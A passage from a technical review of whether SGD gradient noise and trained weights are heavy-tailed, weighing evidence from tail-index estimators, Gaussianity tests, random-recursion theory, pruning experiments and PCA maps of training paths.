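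| Equal size, correlation of 0.1 within each block | 1.14 |
| All entries in a block identical | 1.00 |

Correlation has a large effect because the errors add up instead of cancelling. If all 10,000 entries in a block are the same, their sum is 10,000 times as large as each entry, and the estimator returns an index of 1. Some positive correlation is likely in real networks. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at the unit it feeds into, multiplied by the activation of the unit it comes from. ReLU activations are never negative, so a single example pushes all the weights into a given unit in the same direction.

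Increasing the batch size shrinks the noise in all the weights by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. Correlated Gaussian noise would therefore also give an estimate that hardly depends on the batch size. This calculation does not prove that correlation produced the published values of 1.0 to 1.2, but it makes them weak evidence of heavy tails.

### Comparing batches instead of weights

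Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether the noise from batch to batch is Gaussian. Every 100 steps they drew 1,000 batches at random, computed the noise vector for each, and projected the vectors onto 1,000 random directions. They then applied two standard tests for a Gaussian to the 1,000 numbers from each direction. To check the tests themselves, they ran them on artificial alpha-stable data, and the tests correctly rejected the Gaussian for indices between about 0.2 and 1.8.

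For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096. With batches of 256 it looked Gaussian at first and non-Gaussian later, and with batches of 32 it never looked Gaussian. The other architectures behaved similarly. This is hard to reconcile with alpha-stable noise, because adding examples to a batch changes the width of a stable distribution but not its shape. If the non-Gaussian noise at a batch size of 32 were alpha-stable, the noise would also be non-Gaussian at 4,096.

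Projecting onto random directions can hide heavy tails in single weights, however. Suppose each batch disturbed only one weight out of a million, chosen at random, by $+1$ or $-1$. Each weight's noise would be zero in almost every batch, which is far from Gaussian. But the projection of each noise vector would be plus or minus one coordinate of the random direction, and those coordinates are nearly Gaussian, so the 1,000 projected values would pass the tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence against infinite variance, because the projected noise would also have infinite variance, but weaker evidence that the noise in each weight is Gaussian.

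In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested each row and each column of the gradient table for a power law and for a Gaussian. They kept the weights fixed and computed gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 images with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and for 200 batches with ResNet-18. The results table gives the percentage of rows and columns that passed each test on CIFAR-10.

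| Network | Columns (across weights): power law | Columns: Gaussian | Rows (across batches): power law | Rows: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, random weights | 81.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 66.8 |
| LeNet, trained | 69.2 | 0 | 0 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 54.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-18, trained | 82.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 93.5 |

Xie and colleagues trace the power law in the columns to the covariance of the gradients. Its eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, also fall as a power law, so a few directions have far more noise than the rest. This is a more realistic version of the 99%-and-1% example. They conclude that the heavy tail Şimşekli and colleagues measured is real but describes differences between weights.

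The paper states the p-value rule backwards, saying that a value above 0.05 rejects the Gaussian and one below 0.05 supports it. The published percentages follow the usual rule, since the average p-value for the untrained LeNet is 0.34 for rows and 0.001 for columns, so the conclusion stands. The paper also groups Panigrahi and colleagues with the supporters of heavy tails, although they found Gaussian noise for large batches.

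The tests are less decisive than the percentages make them seem. Each Gaussian test used 100 randomly chosen values, and a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing an event that happens in one batch in 1,000. The power-law test for LeNet used the largest 1,000 values, which are the top 1.6% of a column but the top 20% of a row. A row that follows a power law only in its most extreme few percent of values would therefore probably fail the test.

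Many rows also failed both tests. For LeNet on handwritten digits, the share of weights whose noise passed the Gaussian test rose from 12.6% for single examples to 65.1% for batches of 100 and 75.5% for batches of 1,000. If all the noise were Gaussian, about 95% would pass. Xie and colleagues suggest that the noise in the remaining weights may follow neither a Gaussian nor a power-law distribution.

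### Why small batches look heavy-tailed

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, argue that the noise has finite variance and looks heavy-tailed only because the batches are too small for the central limit theorem to take effect. They use the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the average of $S$ independent draws can be from a Gaussian. The limit is proportional to

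$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|g|^3}{\sigma^3 \sqrt{S}},$$

where $g$ is the noise from one example and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Convergence can therefore be slow for weights whose noise comes mostly from a few examples.

For instance, suppose the noise in some weight is $+1$ or $-1$ for most training examples but $+100$ or $-100$ for one in 1,000. The kurtosis is 827 for single examples, 28.7 for batches of 32, 6.2 for batches of 256 and 3.2 for batches of 4,096. About 3% of batches of 32 contain a large example, and their noise is about 18 times the usual size. These batches would act like jumps, but at a batch size of 4,096 the large examples would blend into nearly Gaussian noise. Panigrahi and colleagues also found that the noise was closer to Gaussian with larger batches.

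This could also be why noise becomes less Gaussian during training. Once a network fits most of its examples, their gradients are small, and a few difficult examples contribute most of the noise. Şimşekli and colleagues first published a histogram of the lengths of AlexNet's noise vectors that combined noise from the whole of training. They corrected it in the extended version of their paper, where the lengths resemble those of Gaussian vectors at the first step but have a heavy tail at the last. Each step's lengths come from different batches at fixed weights, so differences between weights cannot explain the heavy tail.

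Wu and colleagues measured the share of weights in each layer whose noise passed a Gaussian test on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-56 it was above 85% in every layer, even with batches of 64. For AlexNet it varied widely. In the first layer 94% of the weights passed with batches of 128, but in the fourth layer almost none passed with batches of 64. With batches of 2,048, the fourth layer's share was 74% when they tested 200 batches and 56% when they tested 600. More data makes a test better at detecting small departures from a Gaussian, so pass rates from a few hundred batches probably overstate the share of weights with Gaussian noise. The test also counted weights as Gaussian when their noise was always zero because of inactive ReLU units.

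### The replies from the heavy-tailed side

The extended paper by Şimşekli and colleagues added a test of whether the noise is alpha-stable. A sum of stable draws has the same tail index as a single draw, so they split the noise into equal parts and compared the index of one part with that of the sum of two others, then did the same with the sum of three. They accepted the noise as stable if the larger of the two gaps was below about 0.05. Every network trained on handwritten digits passed. On CIFAR-10, some networks narrowly failed, and some hidden layers in networks with 256 units per layer were very far from stable.

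The threshold is informal and was chosen because it is small compared with the estimated indices. A more serious problem is that correlated Gaussian noise would also pass the test. If we add two independent Gaussian lists with the same correlations, the sum has those correlations too, so the estimator returns the same wrong index before and after. The test can detect some kinds of noise that are not stable, but passing it is not evidence that the index is below 2.

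Battash and Lindenbaum accepted the objection to pooling and fitted the noise in each weight separately across batches. They wanted to know how training escapes a minimum, so they used trained networks and sampled 150 weights from each. Three were ResNets trained on the CINIC-10 image set, and the fourth was the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives the average squared error of three fitted distributions, which is comparable only within a row.

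| Network | Batch size | Gaussian | Alpha-stable, one index for all weights | Alpha-stable, separate index per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 400 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 8 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A single index for all the weights fits the ResNets worse than a Gaussian does, which is evidence against the original 2019 model's assumption that all weights share an index. A separate index for each weight fits best in every case. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the alpha-stable family contains the Gaussian and has one more parameter. The squared error also depends mostly on the middle of the histogram, where most of the data is, rather than on the tails. The fits are decent evidence that the noise in many weights is not Gaussian, even with batches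 of 400, but finite-variance noise with occasional large values could produce the same result.

Battash and Lindenbaum also tested the theory indirectly. They trained small networks on three tabular data sets with a batch size of 256 until the weights reached a minimum, then cut the batch size to 32 and counted the steps until the weights escaped. Their formula, which assumes heavy-tailed noise, predicted how this escape time depends on the learning rate better than a Gaussian formula with the same number of free parameters. With even smaller batches the results were mixed, and for one data set the formula overestimated the escape time.

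### Noise in language models

The case for heavy-tailed gradient noise is stronger for language than for images. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found heavy-tailed noise in BERT, a language model, and more concentrated noise in a ResNet image classifier. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) cite this and later work and attribute the difference to Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency tends to be inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and a very large number are rare.

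Rare words cause extreme gradient noise in language models. The input weights that represent a word receive a gradient only when the word occurs, unless the model also uses them for its output. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, the units of text that the model reads, and a batch has 32 passages of 512 tokens. The word then appears in about 1.6% of batches, and its weights have no gradient in the rest. If the gradient has the same size and a random sign whenever the word appears, its kurtosis is about 60. Making the batch ten times as large reduces the kurtosis to about 7, but words that are ten times as rare then have a kurtosis of about 60. Under Zipf's law there are always rarer words, so larger batches do not remove the effect as they would for images.

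Yu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2, which is small by current standards, and report that its gradient noise matches the model they use in their proofs. In this model, for some power $p$ between 1 and 2, the absolute value of the noise in each weight, raised to the power $p$, has a finite average. The limit on this average can grow with the size of the full gradient for that weight, a new feature that allows larger noise where the loss is steeper. The model allows infinite variance, but noise with finite variance also has a finite average for every such $p$. The match is therefore consistent with heavy tails but does not establish a tail index below 2. Yu and colleagues use the model to explain why some optimisers outperform others on language models.

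### What infinite variance can mean with finite data

At fixed weights, the gradient noise from a finite training set has finite variance, whatever its histogram looks like. Wu and colleagues prove that the variance is finite even with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, if the data have finite fourth moments, the activation functions have bounded slopes, and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Images meet the condition on the data because pixel values have a fixed range. So, strictly speaking, the gradient noise of an image classifier at fixed weights cannot have a tail index below 2.

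Infinite variance could still be a useful approximation for noise from a finite training set. In a list of 50,000 draws from a power law with an index of 1.5, the largest value is typically about 1,400 times the scale of an ordinary one. The list has finite variance, but a few entries account for most of it, and the variance typically grows by about 26% each time the list doubles in length. The claim is therefore testable, because the measured variance of the noise should keep rising as we include more examples. For the approximation to be useful, the power law must also hold for batches with noise large enough to move the weights out of a valley. A finite list limits how large the noise can be, and averaging over a large enough batch brings the noise closer to a Gaussian.

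There are also intermediate possibilities. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, consider noise for which the probability of a value above $t$ is at most of order

$$e^{-c(\log t)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this would be a power law. For larger $\beta$ the tail is thinner than any power law, so the variance and all higher moments are finite, but it is heavier than any exponential. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian, has a tail of this kind with $\beta = 2$. Other groups have found that the gradients passed backwards through a network's layers have nearly lognormal sizes, though these gradients are not the same as the gradient noise.

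Tong and colleagues argue that heavy tails still matter when a finite data set limits the size of the noise, because a guarantee based on a huge limit can be worse than one based on the shape of the tail. The shape also has a large effect in their own theory, where the bound on the gradients along the path contains the factor $\exp\!\big(2(\log(T/\delta))^{1/\beta}\big)$. Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 100,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, this factor is about 3,000 at $\beta = 2$ and 350,000 at $\beta = 1.5$. They describe the exact tail law of gradient noise as still under debate.

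## How can weights become heavy-tailed when the data are not?

In papers on training, "heavy-tailed" can describe the gradient noise at fixed weights, the distribution of the weights, or the spectrum of a layer. The distribution of the weights means the values that a weight takes late in a long run, or across many runs with different random batches. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. Each of these can have a heavy tail without the others. For instance, SGD on five ordinary examples can give a weight a distribution with infinite variance.

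### A random factor at each step

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and predicts $a\theta$ for an input $a$. The loss on an example with answer $y$ is $\tfrac12(a\theta - y)^2$, which has curvature $a^2$. The training set has four examples with $a^2 = 5$ and one with $a^2 = 30$, so the average curvature is 10. Let $\theta^*$ be the weight that minimizes the average loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent reaches $\theta^*$ in one step, because it multiplies the error $\theta - \theta^*$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$.

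SGD with a batch of one behaves very differently. Its update is

$$\theta_{k+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta a^2)(\theta_k - \theta^*) + \eta a\,(y - a\theta^*),$$

where $a$ and $y$ come from the example it has drawn. The factor in front of the old error is 0.5 for four of the examples and $-2$ for the fifth. The error therefore usually halves, but one step in five doubles it. This is multiplicative noise: its size grows with the distance from the minimum.

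Four doublings in a row have a probability of 1 in 625 and make the error 16 times as large. The probability of $k$ doublings in a row is $0.2^k$. Sequences with some halvings in between can also reach $2^k$ times the usual error, so the total probability of reaching that size is about $0.25^k$, which is $(2^k)^{-2}$. The probability of an error larger than $x$ therefore falls roughly as $x^{-2}$. This is a power law with a tail index of 2, so the variance is infinite. The average squared error over many runs rises by the same amount at every step.

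Whether the weight has a heavy tail depends on the learning rate. At 0.05 the factors are 0.75 and $-0.5$, and the weight stays within a bounded range. A factor can exceed 1 in size only if the learning rate is above 2 divided by the largest curvature of any example's loss, which is $2/30 \approx 0.067$ here. Between 0.067 and 0.1, the weight has a power-law tail but a finite variance.

The heavy tail also requires that the last term in the update is not always zero. If $\theta^*$ fitted all five examples exactly, this term would always be zero and the error would shrink to zero. Large networks often fit all their training examples, so they may not meet this condition.

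### Finding the tail index

The tail index follows from a short argument. Suppose that after a long time the probability of an error larger than $x$ is $c\,x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. Let $M$ be the random factor for the next step. When the error is large, the additive term hardly matters, so the next error exceeds $x$ if the current one exceeds $x/|M|$. The probability of this is $c\,x^{-\alpha}|M|^\alpha$ for a given $M$, and $c\,x^{-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|M|^\alpha$ on average. If the distribution has settled, one more step leaves it unchanged, which requires

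$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|1 - \eta a^2\big|^{\alpha} = 1.$$

For the five examples, the condition is $0.8 \times 2^{-\alpha} + 0.2 \times 2^{\alpha} = 1$, and its positive solution is $\alpha = 2$. The distribution settles only if the average of $\log|M|$ is negative, which means the error shrinks in a typical stretch of training. Kesten worked out the general theory of such random recursions in 1973.

Gaussian inputs with variance 1 can be arbitrarily large, so the weight has a power-law tail at every learning rate. The condition gives the following values.

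| Learning rate | Tail index | Long-run distribution of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 4 | finite variance |
| 0.67 | 2 | variance becomes infinite |
| 1.05 | 1 | average size becomes infinite |
| 2.42 | 0 | no long-run distribution above this rate |

### The critical learning rate

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, extended this analysis to linear regression with $d$ weights and a batch size of $S$. They assumed independent Gaussian inputs whose coordinates have variance $v$, which is also the curvature of the average loss in every direction. Each step then multiplies the expected squared length of a large error by

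$$1 - 2\eta v + \eta^2 v^2\,\frac{d + S + 1}{S}.$$

The variance is finite as long as this is below 1, so it becomes infinite at the critical learning rate

$$\eta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2S}{v\,(d + S + 1)}.$$

Full-batch gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to $2/v$, and so is the average weight over many SGD runs. For $d = 100$ and $v = 1$, that limit is 2, but the variance of the SGD weights becomes infinite at a much smaller learning rate.

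| Batch size | Critical learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 |

The critical rate is low for small batches because a single example's loss is much more sharply curved than the average loss. Its curvature is about 100 in the direction of the example's input and zero in every perpendicular direction. At a learning rate of 0.02, a step on that example multiplies the error in the input's direction by about $1 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1$, so any higher rate makes that error grow.

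Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the tail index falls (the tails get heavier) as the learning rate, the curvature or the number of weights rises, and that it rises with the batch size. For the learning rate, curvature and batch size, the proof covers indices of at least 1. They link this result to the jump theory, in which heavier tails lead to faster escapes. If sharper minima have heavier tails, SGD should leave them sooner. Concurrent work by Hodgkinson and Mahoney found power laws for a much wider class of algorithms that contract on average but not at every step, though it does not provide an explicit formula for the index.

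These theorems assume that the algorithm uses each example only once and that the loss is quadratic. A real network's loss is at best approximately quadratic near a minimum, so the power law may not hold for excursions outside this region. With Gaussian data, the variance is finite after any finite number of steps and becomes infinite only in the limit. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the diverging moment grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. Short training runs may therefore show little of the tail.

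In linear regression, their experiments agree with the theory. They ran SGD 1,600 times on Gaussian data with 100 weights, and the estimated tail index fell as the learning rate rose or the batch size shrank, dropping below 1 at the most extreme settings. When they replaced SGD with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, nearly all the estimates were around 2, the value for a Gaussian. This matters because most large models are trained with Adam, which rescales updates in a similar way.

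The evidence from neural networks is weaker. Repeating each run thousands of times would have taken too much computation, so Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues treated all the weights in a layer as independent draws from a single distribution. In fully connected networks, the estimated tail index fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the same held for layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. This method has the same problem as pooling gradient noise, because it measures how weights differ from one another, not how any one weight varies.

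### Heavy tails from Brownian motion

If the noise grows with the distance from the minimum, a continuous path can produce heavy tails too. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, showed that near a minimum the variance of the gradient noise is a quadratic function of the weight, approximately

$$C(\theta) = c_0 + c_1(\theta - \theta^*)^2.$$

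The constant $c_1$ measures how much the curvature varies from batch to batch. They checked this by measuring the noise around minima of two image classifiers, and found curves close to quadratic with their lowest points near the minima. They then put this variance into an SDE with ordinary Brownian motion and obtained the long-run density

$$p(\theta) \propto \left[1 + \frac{c_1}{c_0}(\theta - \theta^*)^2\right]^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{h}{\eta\, c_1},$$

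where $h$ is the curvature at the minimum. This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails. The tails become heavier as the learning rate rises, or as the curvature varies more between batches. If the curvature does not vary, $c_1 = 0$ and the distribution is Gaussian.

The model also weakens the argument that fast escapes from valleys require jumps. For a wall height of 0.1 and a noise variance $\eta c_0$ of 0.01, the exponential factor in the escape time was about 490 million with Brownian noise of constant strength. In Meng and colleagues' formula, the corresponding factor is

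$$\left(1 + \frac{2H}{\kappa\,\eta c_0}\right)^{\kappa - 1/2},$$

where $H$ is the wall height. At $\kappa = 3$ this is about 160, and doubling the height multiplies it by less than 5. Fast escapes are therefore not evidence of infinite-variance noise.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues had considered a similar equation and objected that its tails at any given time are only lognormal. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, studied the long run instead, for linear regression with any data set. In their equation, the noise covariance is proportional to the loss times the Hessian, so the noise grows as the loss rises. Without weight decay, their bounds on the tail index are

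$$1 + \frac{2S}{\eta h_1} - \frac{h_2 + h_3 + \cdots}{h_1} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 1 + \frac{2S}{\eta h_1},$$

where $h_1$ is the sharpness and $h_2, h_3, \dots$ are the other curvatures. The lower bound needs a learning rate below $2S$ divided by the sum of all the curvatures. The bounds are close if one direction dominates, but with 100 equal curvatures they differ by 99. If the model can fit the training data exactly, the theory requires some weight decay, because otherwise the noise disappears at the minimum.

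These results refute a 2020 claim by Şimşekli and others that an SDE with Brownian motion cannot accurately represent the heavy-tailed behaviour of SGD. Such an SDE can do so as long as the noise depends on the weights, though the match is imperfect for large batches. With the exact noise covariance for the Gaussian regression above, the Brownian equation gives a critical learning rate of $2S/(v(d+1))$. For 100 weights, this is within 1% of the true value at a batch size of 1, but about twice the true value at a batch size of 100.

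Jiao and Keller-Ressel also trained linear models 1,000 times from different starting points, on artificial data and small images of digits, and fitted alpha-stable and Student-t distributions to the final weights. A standard test rejected the alpha-stable distribution in all three settings (p-values of 0.002 to 0.022) but did not reject the Student-t (0.43 to 0.80). The alpha-stable fit overestimated how heavy the tails were, as expected if the true tail index is above 2, because non-Gaussian stable distributions have indices below 2. These results do not contradict the theorems of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, which give a stable distribution for averages over many steps, not for the final weights.

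The same comparison is less convincing for a small neural network. The reported p-value for the Student-t is 0.87, with a test statistic of 0.061. But at the sample size that the linear-model results imply, that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.05, which would make the Student-t a borderline fit.

### When the gradient noise is heavy-tailed too

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients*, start from the opposite assumption, that the gradient noise already has a tail index $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. They then calculate how often SGD ends far from a minimum. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the result for small learning rates is

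$$P(\text{error} > u) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha h \eta}\; P\big(\text{noise} > u/\eta\big).$$

Nearly every large error comes from a single large shock. A shock must exceed $u/\eta$ to move the weight by more than $u$. The drift then shrinks its effect at a rate $h$, so an older shock must have been larger to leave the same error. Adding up the probabilities over all past steps gives the factor in front. At $\eta = 0.01$, $h = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, this factor is 67, the same as if the last 67 steps counted in full and earlier ones not at all.

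If the gradient noise is additive and heavy-tailed, the learning rate and batch size change how often large errors occur, but the weights have the same tail index as the noise. If the noise is purely multiplicative, the learning rate and batch size change the tail index of the weights. Doubling the curvature halves the probability of a large error in the additive case, if the noise stays the same, but makes the tails heavier in the multiplicative case. Experiments that vary one setting at a time could in principle distinguish the two mechanisms.

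Li, Lei and colleagues simulated SGD on a loss with ten weights and noise with a tail index of 1.5. The theory predicts that batches of 4 and 16 reduce the probability of a large error to 0.5 and 0.25 of its value for single examples, and the simulations gave 0.487 and 0.252. They also simulated regression with random inputs, which adds multiplicative noise. At a learning rate of $1/d$, errors above the tested thresholds were about 4.3 times as frequent as the formula predicts. At a tenth of that rate, they were only 8% to 12% more frequent. Multiplicative noise therefore matters mainly when the learning rate is close to the critical value, about $2/d$ for single examples. The theory assumes a single minimum and a fixed number of weights, so it does not cover movement between valleys.

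### Heavy-tailed spectra without any noise

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having heavy-tailed entries. Martin and Mahoney found that many well-trained networks have layers whose eigenvalues follow a power law. Some researchers attributed this to heavy-tailed weights, since a matrix with independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed entries has a heavy-tailed spectrum. But a matrix can also have a few very large eigenvalues because its entries share a pattern, even if no single entry is unusually large.

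In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed gradient noise by training on the whole data set at every step. Their network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, and it learned a target function that depends on one direction in the input space. The eigenvalues of the initial random weights formed a compact bulk. After one step at a large learning rate, a single eigenvalue separated from the bulk, and its eigenvector tended to align with the target's direction. Further steps spread the bulk until the spectrum had a heavy tail.

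With Adam, this took 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, about 10,000 at 0.1 and a million at 0.01. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 2,000, because the scaling factors in this network make its gradients very small. Heavy-tailed spectra also appeared in selected layers of two standard image classifiers after 10 full-batch steps with Adam. A heavy-tailed spectrum is therefore not evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise, or even of any noise during training.

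### Do heavier tails make networks easier to compress?

Pruning compresses a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. In *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) proved that pruning works well for large networks if the weights in each layer become independent draws from a power law with an index below 2. A few weights then account for most of the sum of squares, so if we keep any fixed fraction of the largest weights, however small, the relative error goes to zero as the network grows.

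The index strongly affects how quickly this happens. The table gives the approximate error from keeping only the largest 10% of the weights, as a fraction of the full weight vector's length.

| Distribution of the weights | One million weights | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, index 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Power law, index 1.95 | 37% | 24% |
| Gaussian | 75% | 75% |

Barsbey and colleagues tested the idea on fully connected and convolutional networks, which they trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted every training image. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size gave a lower estimated index, and networks with lower indices kept more of their accuracy after pruning. However, the average indices in the pruning experiments were about 1.87 to 2.00, close to the boundary where the theorem stops applying. A stable distribution with an index of 1.95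 also compresses less well than the table suggests, because most of it is nearly Gaussian.

Unequal scales could also explain these results. The same estimator gave 1.87 for the pooled Gaussian list in which 1% of the entries were ten times as large. That list is also compressible, since those larger entries account for half the sum of squares. The experiments are good evidence that a high ratio of learning rate to batch size makes networks easier to prune, but weaker evidence that a power law is the reason.

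### Do heavier tails improve generalisation?

Barsbey and colleagues also proved an upper limit on a pruned network's error on new data, which is lower for more compressible networks. In their experiments, the networks with the highest estimated indices had the worst test accuracy. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from about 72% to 80%. But they varied the index by changing the learning rate and batch size, which also affect many other properties of training, including the sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured. The correlation therefore can't show which of these changes was responsible for the differences in accuracy.

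Heavier tails do not always accompany better generalisation. In Kothapalli and colleagues' noise-free experiments with Adam, learning rates from 0.01 to 1 produced spectra with exponents between 2 and 2.5, and heavier tails within this range went with lower test error. At learning rates above 100, the exponents fell below 1.8, but the networks did not generalise better. Because the learning rate changed both the tails and the test error, heavy tails may result from useful learning rather than cause it.

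Most of the theory covers plain SGD, but practitioners usually add momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They bounded how much replacing one training example changes the distribution of the trained weights. A small change guarantees a small gap between training and test error. For quadratic losses with alpha-stable noise, they proved that the bound with momentum is never lower than the bound without it. A higher bound does not prove a larger gap, so they also ran experiments. Plain SGD had the smaller gap on artificial data in every setting, and better test accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

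This is hard to attribute to momentum itself. Dang and colleagues control momentum with a friction parameter $\gamma$, and each update carries over a share $1 - \eta\gamma$ of the last one. In the artificial-data experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.05, the shares were 87.5% and 75%. The run with the larger share had the smaller gap, although plain SGD, which carries nothing over, did best. Friction also changes the effective learning rate, $\eta/\gamma$, which was 0.02 and 0.01 in these runs, compared with 0.05 for plain SGD. The experiments added heavy-tailed noise artificially, and Dang and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why momentum would be harmful.

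## Why do pictures of a landscape mislead in millions of dimensions?

People often explain training as a ball rolling through hills and valleys, with two dimensions for the weights and one for the loss. Several things that are true in that picture are false in a billion dimensions, which limits how much of either theory anyone can visualise.

### Almost all directions are perpendicular

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in a plane, the average absolute value of the cosine is 0.64. In $n$ dimensions the average is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.000025 for a billion weights, so two random directions in that space are typically within 0.002 degrees of a right angle.

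In the lazy regime, the distance that the weights travel hardly depends on how many there are. A move of length 1 spread evenly over a billion weights changes each by about 0.00003. If the weights start at a size of about 1, this change would be invisible in a histogram. But if the gradient of the output has length 10 and the move points along it, the output changes by 10. A random move of the same length changes the output by about 0.0003. To change it by 10, a random move would have to be about 31,600 long, as long as the weight vector itself. We therefore can't tell much about the effect on the output from the distance the weights move unless we also know the direction.

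Noise near a minimum also behaves differently in high dimensions. In the one-weight example from the first section, SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the weight fluctuating around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.23. With a billion independent copies of this weight, each one keeps crossing its best value, but the distance of the whole weight vector from the minimum is about 7,255 and varies by only about 0.15. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derive the general result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. A noisy path that starts at the bottom of a high-dimensional bowl moves outwards to a fixed distance, then wanders over a sphere of that radius and never returns to the centre. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 shrinks the radius in the example to about 2,240, so the weights get closer to the minimum but still do not reach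 it.

### Smooth curves from pure noise

To draw a training run, researchers save the weights at many moments and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the saved points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. Plotting the path along these two directions gives a flat map. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, drew such maps for image classifiers and found that two directions held 40% to 90% of the variation. They concluded that training paths lie in an extremely low-dimensional space.

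Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance in component $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Their total of 76% is within the range that Li and colleagues found for real training, even though the walk uses a new dimension at every step.

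The steps of a random walk in millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is about $|t - s|$ in every run. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, apart from a rotation, and PCA gives nearly the same picture each time. Over a walk of $n$ steps, component $k$ follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with a height proportional to $1/k$. Since $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola with no visible randomness.

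The map preserves the rough layout of the walk, because positions far apart in time are also far apart in space, but it loses nearly all of the motion. For a walk of 1,000 steps, the plane of the first two components contains 76% of the variance of the positions but only 0.2% of the squared length of the steps.

These formulas hold for any random steps with mean zero and finite variance, as long as the noise is spread over many more directions than there are steps. They do not cover infinite-variance noise, where a single jump could account for most of the variance. The map would then show two clusters joined by a straight line.

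Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared the formulas with real training. They recorded 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end of a run of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The maps from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more of the variance, which suggests a steady drift. Real training is not a random walk, since the loss falls. But noise alone would produce a smooth PCA map, so only departures from a random walk's shares of the variance (61%, 15%, 7% and so on) are evidence about training.

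### Slices through the loss surface

Li and colleagues are better known for their pictures of the loss. They start from the weights of a trained network, choose two random directions, and compute the loss at a grid of points in the plane they span. The result looks like a relief map with the trained network at its centre.

The scale of the weights can distort a picture of the loss landscape. A shift of fixed length is a larger relative change for a network with small weights, so its minimum looks sharper. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. The small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, the small-batch minimum looked like the sharper of the two, although the small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases.

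Their remedy is filter normalisation. A filter is a group of weights that together detect one pattern. Filter normalisation rescales the random direction so that the part of it that applies to each filter has the same length as that filter. After this correction, the large-batch minima looked slightly sharper than the small-batch ones, and across their experiments sharper minima had higher test error. Later work has found exceptions to this link, as the first section described.

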